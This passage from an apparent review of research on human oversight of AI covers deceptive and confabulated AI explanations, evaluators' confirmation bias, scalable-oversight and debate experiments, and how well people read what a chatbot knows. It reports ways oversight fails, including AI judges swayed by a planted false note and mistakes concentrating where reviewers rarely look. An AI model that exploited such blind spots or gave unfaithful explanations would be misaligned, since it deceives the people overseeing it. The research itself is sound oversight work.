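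Bad logic was the cue that helped people here. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. The fact that a town has a large harbor, for example, would not show that its mayor has banned fishing. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Adding a reason to the label had raised belief by about the same amount, so an invalid reason may have been no more persuasive than the label alone. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

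People who did better on a test of analytic thinking, made up of three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They may have been overconfident, but they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may also have made them feel more knowledgeable.

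Danry and colleagues propose teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but they did not test this training, and logic can't expose a false premise. A course on confabulation would be a poor substitute, because people's false explanations, such as "I love blondes", often make sense.

People also cannot rely on an adviser's sincerity. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human advisers were no more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had first chosen than when they argued against it. People rated the AI advisers as more persuasive and more reliable than the human ones.

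### Invented reasons for Eurovision results

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that had nothing to do with how the predictions were made. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. They then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI that used only the song's title, singer, country and lyrics. The researchers had actually chosen the predictions themselves, so that half were wrong. To create the explanations, they picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write as if that line had mattered most. Half of the participants saw these explanations.

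The explanations did not make people follow the AI more. Both groups switched to its prediction in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who saw explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI (a median of −0.22, against −0.55 for the others, on a scale from −2 to 2). There were too few people to rule out a modest effect in either comparison.

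Some of the explanations contained a clear sign that they were invented. One praised "the singer's emotive delivery" and the upbeat tempo, though the AI supposedly had no access to the music. No participant remarked on this, and two of the 23 who answered questions about the explanations thought the AI had based its predictions on the melody or the instruments.

Knowing about confabulation would help an overseer notice this cue more directly than the other cues. Someone who had learned that people cite plausible causes without knowing the real ones might ask how an AI that had only read the lyrics could know about the singer's delivery.

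But people who noticed the cue would have learned only that the explanation was unfaithful. The researchers had invented explanations for both right and wrong predictions, so rejecting every prediction that came with one would not have helped people tell which predictions were right. The sensible response would have been to ignore the explanation and judge the song, which people may find hard. In the first study reported in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020), participants who saw a simple warning about confusing correlation with causation agreed less even with reasonable claims.

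People may also respond to how faithful an explanation is without being able to report it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants reported similar trust in a highly accurate system whether its explanations were largely faithful or random. But they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

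### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked a source. Across all the questions, participants found the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

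The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight questions that had two possible answers, with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
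| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

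Most participants (189 of 308) gained little from the sources because they never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a source rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. These sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a chatbot provides. Some people treated the presence of sources as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine said they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources, although the researchers had chosen at random which answers included them.

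The third cue, self-contradiction, appeared by accident in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. With only three such explanations, part of the gap may be due to the questions themselves. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

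A course on confabulation would give overseers a good reason to check an AI's sources, since psychologists catch false explanations by comparing them with outside evidence. It would help less with spotting contradictions, because people's false explanations rarely contain signs that they are false. Ordinary readers already find contradictions suspicious, and 19 participants said they had disagreed with the AI because of them.

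Many false explanations leave something out but contain no contradiction. In the experiment with planted errors in *Critical or Compliant?*, people had the most trouble detecting omissions.

### When the reader can check

Explanations sometimes do help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and found the right answer themselves on 27.5% of the questions the AI got wrong. Among people who also saw the AI's explanations, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, which implies a d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of at least 1.2. This group answered 72.5% of the questions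 correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a reason for such differences. An explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. But in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, nothing in a student's record settled whether the student would pass, so even a careful reader could judge only how convincing the explanation sounded.

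The same theory may explain why reasoning text did fairly well on the exam problems, since the text contains calculations that a high school graduate can partly follow. The theory fits another result of Cohen and colleagues less well. They also tested visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and the AI's explanations did not improve accuracy even though the whole puzzle was in view. In one version, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. Checking a verbal account of shapes against a picture may take more effort than checking an argument against a text. A different model wrote these explanations, which may also account for some of the difference.

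*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested the effect of effort more directly. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the task was hard to do without them. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and followed wrong advice more. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. So people who accept a wrong answer may know how to check it but decide it isn't worth the effort. Teaching them about confabulation would change that decision only if it convinced them that the explanation was likely to be wrong.

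Making evidence easier to reach may work better. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two documents containing the AI's evidence were one click away on the same screen. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Participants in the 2026 study used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 1.0. The study had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the evidence helped.

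Explaining the verdict, or how certain the AI was, had no detectable effect on which verdicts people used, but people who had an explanation checked less. Between 55% and 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those who had no explanation. Skipping documents seems to have done no harm here, but it would be risky if the explanation misreported them. Participants who read both the explanation and the documents could use such mismatches, and one said that the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

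## Evaluators who look for confirmation when checking an AI

Checking the evidence behind an AI's answer can make an overseer more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people spent about 20 minutes researching each of an AI system's answers online. They tended to become more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, even though the researchers had told them it made mistakes. Older research on human reasoning helps explain this and suggests a partial remedy.

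### Wanting an answer and expecting one

Motivated reasoning usually starts with a wish for a particular conclusion, while confirmation bias needs only an expectation that it is true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, but that they search their memories in a biased way to build it. A student who wants to believe he will do well may recall more of his successes than his failures, and may invent a theory about why his personality suits academic work. He feels objective because he has reasons, and doesn't realize that he could have built the opposite case from other memories.

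Wanting to be accurate often helps. People who expect to justify their judgments to others tend to think harder and are less prone to several biases, but in experiments by Philip Tetlock this worked only when people knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. Kunda adds that wanting to be accurate reduces a bias only when people know a better way of reasoning and recognize it as better. Otherwise, extra effort can make judgments worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone let irrelevant details influence them more.

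Psychologists argued for years about whether motives were needed to explain such results, since people might draw flattering conclusions only because the conclusions fit what they already believed. The distinction matters for oversight. A pharmacist with no stake in whether an AI system is right may still expect it to be, because it usually is, and reminding her to be impartial doesn't change that expectation.

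Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a more specific instruction. They attribute several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One experiment examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Kunda's condition may explain the difference, since telling people to be fair doesn't tell them how.

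### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

People also reason more carefully about arguments they think someone else made. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a version of the choice blindness trick. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer, plus a different answer and an argument for it, and could change their minds. The researchers had written these arguments but attributed them to other participants.

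On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. About half (53%) later said they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't just being harsher.

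A second experiment, with 174 people, shows how little participants had checked these arguments when they first made them. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could revise the answer. Those who later missed the swap gave up 24% of their right answers at this stage and 20% of their wrong ones, so writing a justification did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When they saw their arguments presented as someone else's, they rejected 43% of those for right answers and 69% of those for wrong ones. Their sensitivity to this difference (d′) rose from about zero to 0.7.

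The swap made the second judgment easier because it always left participants with two answers, one of which was right, so guessing would have been right half the time. Participants ended up with the right answer 62% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second, compared with 41% and 43% when they had worked alone. Having fewer options therefore explains some of the improvement, but not all of it.

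Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. The researchers left out the people who noticed the swap, and those people had tended to do well on the problems. The others may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. But on most of the problems without a swap, people who had noticed it elsewhere also rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones.

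These results suggest that someone other than the author should check a piece of reasoning. But the participants also believed they had given a different answer, so they were judging an argument they disagreed with. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people also judge others' arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. So a pharmacist who has read an AI system's answer and found it convincing is not much better placed to check it than its author. A colleague who works out her own answer before reading the system's would probably check it better.

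Having a second AI system do the checking doesn't avoid the problem if that system knows the first verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers gave AI judges tools for checking facts and had them evaluate the work of other AI systems. A single false note about an earlier screening's outcome led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts. The judges could collect the right evidence on their own, but they often shaped their investigation to reach the verdict in the note.

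### Questioning a model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues study scalable oversight, or how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Their first study tested whether people could improve on the answers of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by questioning it. Each of 192 people in the United Kingdom answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers had asked the model these questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

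The instructions said the assistant was usually but not always right, and a comprehension question tested whether participants understood this. The tutorial also suggested ways to catch errors, such as restarting the conversation and asking about a specific fact from an earlier explanation. Participants first gave their own answer and were right 55% of the time. Half of them then read the model's arguments for each of the two options. Everyone questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes in all per question, and then answered again.

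After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time. This was better than they had done alone but significantly worse than the model's original answers, which were right 75% of the time. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, while the others scored 69%, which was significantly lower.

Participants did much worse when the model was wrong than when it was right. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong (37.5%). The overall score implies that they answered correctly in about 82% of the cases where it was right. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, so participants had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But in every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 wrong answers and abandoned about 13 right ones.

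Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong option, broke the rules or already knew the answer. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

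Reading both arguments helped people on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). People made 72 corrections in total, and a p-value that low implies that those who read both arguments made roughly two thirds of them or more. The researchers found no comparable loss on the questions the model got right. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

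Participants who read arguments for both sides roughly tripled the odds they gave the model's answer, while the others raised them about fivefold. This difference was not detectably larger when the model was wrong, so the arguments may simply have made people more skeptical overall. A little skepticism can correct wrong answers without losing many right ones if people are confident enough in the right ones to stay above 50% when their confidence falls. But it makes their stated probabilities less useful, and the group that read both arguments did worse on a standard measure of such probabilities.

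### Researching the model's answers online

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions from similar fields for at least $840. For each question, they gave a first impression, then read an answer and explanation from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. The researchers again told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The freelancers then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without any chatbot, and gave a final probability. Half of them also had six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

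| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First study: no help | 55% |
| A conversation with the model | 69% |
| Arguments for both options, then a conversation | 73% |
| Second study: GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Either study: copying the model's answer | 75% |

No group did better than it would have by accepting every answer the model gave. Research made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. Participants' written comments help explain why. Many took the absence of a contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One participant who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

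People can rationally grow more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose that 75% of a model's answers are right, and that research exposes 30% of its errors and never casts doubt on a right answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 250 are wrong, and research exposes 75 of those. Of the remaining 925 answers, 750 are right, which is 81%. Someone who finds no problem should therefore go from 75% to 81% confident, even though 175 of those 925 answers are wrong. To show that knowing the AI's answer had biased people's research, the researchers would need to compare it with the research of similar people who didn't know the answer.

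The ten people who worked without AI provide a rough comparison, though the researchers did not assign them at random. They did as well on average as those who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, and another two got only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled people's scores toward GPT-4's own 75%, which would help weaker participants and hold back stronger ones.

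GPT-4's research questions made people slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People became less willing to move toward the right answers and no less willing to move toward the wrong ones. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 wrote for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. One participant described checking whether each point agreed with the AI's answer and accepting the answer because they all did. That strategy catches a mistake only if at least one of the questions exposes it.

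### Why the warning wasn't enough

All of these evaluators knew that the model made mistakes. Those in the first study had also answered a question about it and read tips for catching errors. Some participants in the second study could earn $15 for every right answer on most of the questions, but they too became more confident in wrong answers. Kunda would predict this for people who want to be accurate but lack a better method.

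Requiring participants to read a case for each option before questioning the model did help on wrong answers. It put the opposite possibility in front of them, as in the experiments by Lord and colleagues. In the 2026 test of AI explanations on exam problems, people also accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. Not every change in procedure works. GPT-4's research questions, for example, gave people more to check but did not present a case for the other answer.

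Recchia and colleagues did not teach participants in either study what confirmation bias is, show them examples of their own bias, or have them practice considering the opposite. Such a lesson might have helped, since a lesson on automation bias reduced one kind of error among students in a flying task. A lesson on confirmation bias would need to get overseers to look for the case against an answer when nobody presents it to them.

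A longer exchange between two AI systems may help people more than a single pair of arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy in choosing the right one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Chance could easily produce that change and, by a rough calculation, could also produce the gap between the two groups' final scores.

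The debate experiment also shows why the choice of baseline matters when judging overseers. The AI that argued alone had to defend the wrong statement half the time, so someone who always believed it would have been right only 50% of the time. But five other leading models picked the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time before reading any debate. Someone who asked one of them would have been right far more often than the people who read the debate. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, but Carro and colleagues, unlike Recchia and colleagues, did not compare people with a model's own preferred answer.

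### An earlier success that may not last

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Participants said cross-examining the model had helped, and Bowman's team thought such strategies contributed to the result.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). People who sent none did best. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

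A person who uses their own answer when they know it, and the model's answer otherwise, can get more questions right than either would alone, without judging any arguments. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, including 40% of those the model gets wrong. The person corrects 16 errors, so together they get 76 right. If a better model gets 95 right and the person still knows the answers to 40% of the questions it gets wrong, the person corrects only 2 errors. If the person can't answer any of the questions the better model gets wrong, they correct none.

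The transcripts can't prove that this happened. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination was useless. The strategy also doesn't explain why pairs did well on another of Bowman's tasks, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full. On that task, conversation length had no detectable relation to accuracy.

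### Why better models are harder to beat

Simple deference is a demanding baseline because a person who overrides a good model usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, r the share of right answers that the overseer rejects, and c the share of wrong answers that the overseer corrects. With two options per question, the overseer's accuracy is:

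accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if c/r is greater than p/(1 − p). When the model is right 75% of the time, overseers must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the ratio was about 2.1. The table shows how people with the same rates would do with better models.

| Model's accuracy (simple deference) | Ratio of c to r needed to beat it | Overseer's accuracy at the rates in the first study |
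|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 71% |
| 90% | 9 | 78% |
| 99% | 99 | 82% |

Real overseers would probably defer more to a better model, which would reduce their losses but gain them little. With a d′ of 0.6 and a model that is right 75% of the time, someone who overrode it at the best possible moments would be right only about 75.3% of the time.

Accuracy isn't the only standard, because accepting every answer the model gives lets every error through. The overseers in the first study would have been worth having if missing an error were more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right answer, which could well be true of drug interactions. But if the model were right 99% of the time, and overseers caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates as in the study, missing an error would have to be about 47 times as bad.

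The models in these studies date from 2023, and current ones would probably get far more of the questions right. As errors become rarer, overseers have more reason to expect each answer to be right and fewer chances to practice finding mistakes. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AI systems against human review concentrates their mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. In every game, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

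## People who are good at reading what an AI knows

Some people get much more out of an AI system than others, and their own knowledge explains only part of the difference. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that people did better with a chatbot's help if their messages to it showed more theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes and intends. Few other results link a social skill to success with AI so directly. But theory of mind is different from knowing that people misreport their reasons, and the people in the study were trying to get right answers rather than spot false explanations.

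### Two abilities for each person

The data came from an earlier project, ChatBench, in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered three questions on their own and later answered nine with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned 10 cents for each right answer.

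Raw scores would mix up able people with people who happened to get easy questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a statistical method behind many standardized tests, and gave each person two abilities:

chance of a right answer alone = L(θ − β)

chance of a right answer with AI = L(κ − (β + γ))

Here θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability with AI. The question's difficulty for someone working alone is β, and γ is the change in difficulty with AI. The function L turns the result into a probability, so that 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. Working alone, someone with a θ of 0.5 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with a β of 1.5. If their κ is 1.2 and γ is −0.8, their chance with AI is L(0.5), or 62%.

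Because many people answered each question, some alone and some with AI, the model can estimate the four quantities separately. But three questions reveal little about any one person, so the results describe the group and can't be used to rank individuals.

People working alone got 55.5% of questions right, while GPT-4o got 71% by itself and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one on an estimated 29% of questions and a right one into a wrong one on 8.6%. For Llama, the estimates were 25% and 12.3%.

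People's ability when working alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), so the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. The correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79) among people who had answered six questions alone, so the two abilities probably overlap more than a correlation of 0.34 would mean. But even a correlation of 0.79 would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained by ability when working alone.

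Some participants had to give their own answer before consulting the AI, which shows how well they chose between their answer and the AI's. When the two differed, participants were about 47 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer from the AI than to give up a right answer of their own. The gap was only 14 points in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. A gap of 47 points implies a d′ of at least 1.2, which is high. But people can achieve this partly by deferring to the AI only when they don't know the answer. Riedl and Weidmann also classed the AI as right or wrong by how it answered the question on its own, not by what it told the participant.

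### Scoring theory of mind from prompts

GPT-4.1 scored theory of mind from 0 to 5, based on everything a person had typed to the chatbot about a question. People scored higher if they told the AI what they already knew, spotted information it lacked or asked whether it could be wrong. Greeting or thanking the AI also raised the score. People scored lower if they wrote "answer this question" without including the question, or asked the AI how many years are in a decade.

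To check GPT-4.1's scores, 32 people rated 120 of these conversations. Individual raters hardly agreed (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but averages over about five raters were reliable (0.83). GPT-4.1's scores agreed moderately with those averages (0.42), so they reflect something that people also see, with a lot of noise.

Riedl and Weidmann then estimated how the score related to accuracy. They repeated the analysis with a narrower score that covered only reasoning about what the AI knows and can do.

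| Score | Link with accuracy alone | Additional link when working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All signs of theory of mind | 0.40 (−0.16 to 0.99) | 0.65 (0.02 to 1.26) |
| Reasoning about the AI's knowledge only | 0.50 (−0.49 to 1.51) | 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57) |

These figures are on the same scale as the abilities, so an extra 0.65 would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to about 66%. The estimates in the first column are above zero but have wide intervals, so theory of mind may still help people working alone. The 0.65 is borderline evidence of an additional link, because its interval includes zero under looser starting assumptions (−0.06 to 1.34).

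The narrower score gives firmer evidence because its interval excludes zero by a wide margin. It also leaves out rapport, so the link doesn't depend on being polite to the chatbot. The narrower score's coefficient is larger mostly because people's scores on it varied less. The link is modest with either score. The broad score had a correlation of only 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that their ability working alone didn't predict.

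People with higher scores also got better replies from the AI, while people who were better at answering the questions on their own did not. Each person also tended to get better replies on questions where they showed more theory of mind than usual, which a fixed trait, such as general experience with chatbots, can't explain.

Well-written prompts could explain this, however, because a prompt that gives the AI what it needs will get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the number and length of messages, spelling, readability and how far people departed from the question's original wording. The link with reply quality grew stronger, from 0.16 to 0.24. One reason may be that replies were worse when people departed further from the original wording, which anyone adding context has to do. But none of these controls measures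 whether the prompt contained the right information. GPT-4.1 rated both the prompts and the replies, so its biases could have affected both scores. The accuracy result avoids that problem, and it held up when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the prompts instead. Riedl and Weidmann accept that their evidence can't establish that theory of mind causes the gains.

### Dialogue and one-way advice

For comparison, they analyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants couldn't talk to the AI. The 1,621 participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. Some worked alone, while the others saw the AI's answer and confidence before they answered, usually with an explanation.

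| Task | AI's accuracy | Change in people's accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| LSAT questions | 65% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

On all 23 items the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. But in ChatBench, people improved even on questions that their chatbot usually got wrong by itself.

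Social skill can help a person get better answers from an AI system in a dialogue, because what the person says can change what the AI says. Suppose an AI system tells a pharmacist that a dose is safe, but nobody has told it that the patient's kidneys are failing. If she works out what information the system is missing, she can supply it and get a better answer. If the system only displays a fixed recommendation, the same insight gives her a reason to reject the recommendation but no way to improve it. Many overseers are in this second position because they review what an AI system has already produced.

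The experiments differ in more than whether the advice was fixed. People who saw fixed advice on those 23 items always saw a wrong answer. ChatBench users may often have seen a right one, since Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as too hard for a chatbot if the chatbot got it wrong at least half the time. The tasks and AI systems also differed, and the 2021 data contain no prompts to score, so they can't show that theory of mind matters less for fixed advice.

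Other experiments also show that fixed help doesn't always do harm. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts who saw the AI's evidence and search results but not its verdict did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Dialogue doesn't always protect people either. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned GPT-3.5 usually failed to correct its wrong answers.

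People might also learn to read an AI from experience, without talking to it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed earlier studies and found that people and AI together tended to do better than either working alone when people got both explanations and feedback on their decisions. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, though, explanations had no detectable benefit even with feedback.

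### Right answers and false explanations

A person can be good at working out what an AI knows and still believe whatever it says about itself. A ChatBench user who notices that the chatbot has misread a physics problem can correct it, get the right answer and then accept the chatbot's false account of how it reached that answer. The scoring rewarded people for asking the AI to justify itself, whether or not they believed what it said. Conversely, someone who has studied confabulation knows that explanations can be false, but can't work out from that what a particular chatbot has misunderstood.

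People can correctly judge an AI to be unreliable and still follow its advice. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants found out when an unhelpful assistant had misled them and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but they still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In another experiment, participants who got no feedback sensed that unhelpful assistants were more deceptive, but their estimates of how often an assistant was wrong didn't reflect how helpful it was.

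An experiment that taught people to take an AI's perspective would be better evidence than a correlation. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly similar experiment, described in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Half had ordinary training in Microsoft's Copilot. The other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and feedback. Everyone then had to write a response to concerns about AI, and another AI model graded the responses out of 20.

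The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the "thought partner" group got full marks (77.0% against 61.8%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most documents had the top score. The two groups also worked at different times of day, and 55% of the "thought partner" group submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the others. Even a clear gain would have shown that people wrote better with AI, not that they were better at judging what it says.

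Another approach is to teach people directly where an AI fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) recounts an earlier test in which such teaching helped people working with an image-recognition model but not those answering exam questions with a language model. It suggests the method for finding the language model's weak spots may have been at fault, in which case people were taught an inaccurate list of its weaknesses.

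### Treating AI as humanlike

People develop theory of mind by dealing with other people, so an overseer who relies on it may assume that an AI finds the same things easy and hard that people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with school math problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do better on problems that are easy for people.

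In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. Some participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, while others saw a "black box". With the humanlike version, 55% of participants ended up with the best policy and 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 73% and 15% with the black box. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than the link between theory of mind and accuracy, though it comes from one small experiment with an old model.

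Skill at reading people may therefore carry over poorly to AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw how a human or a language model had done on one task and predicted how it would do on another. They predicted well for humans but poorly for language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them.

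These results don't contradict the ones from ChatBench. The narrower score measured only how well people work out what a chatbot has and hasn't understood, which is different from assuming that it thinks like a person.

Describing AI in less human terms may help people notice flaws in its answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 604 participants a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All the participants then answered factual questions with an AI's help. Which video they saw made no difference to how often they agreed with the AI overall. But those who saw the "machine" video agreed with 87% of its consistent answers and 57% of its self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants.

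The video seems to have made people more sensitive to contradictions. Chen and colleagues suggest that it made people more skeptical, but general skepticism would also have lowered agreement with the consistent answers. Greater sensitivity to contradictions couldn't have made people more accurate in this experiment, because the researchers made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers.

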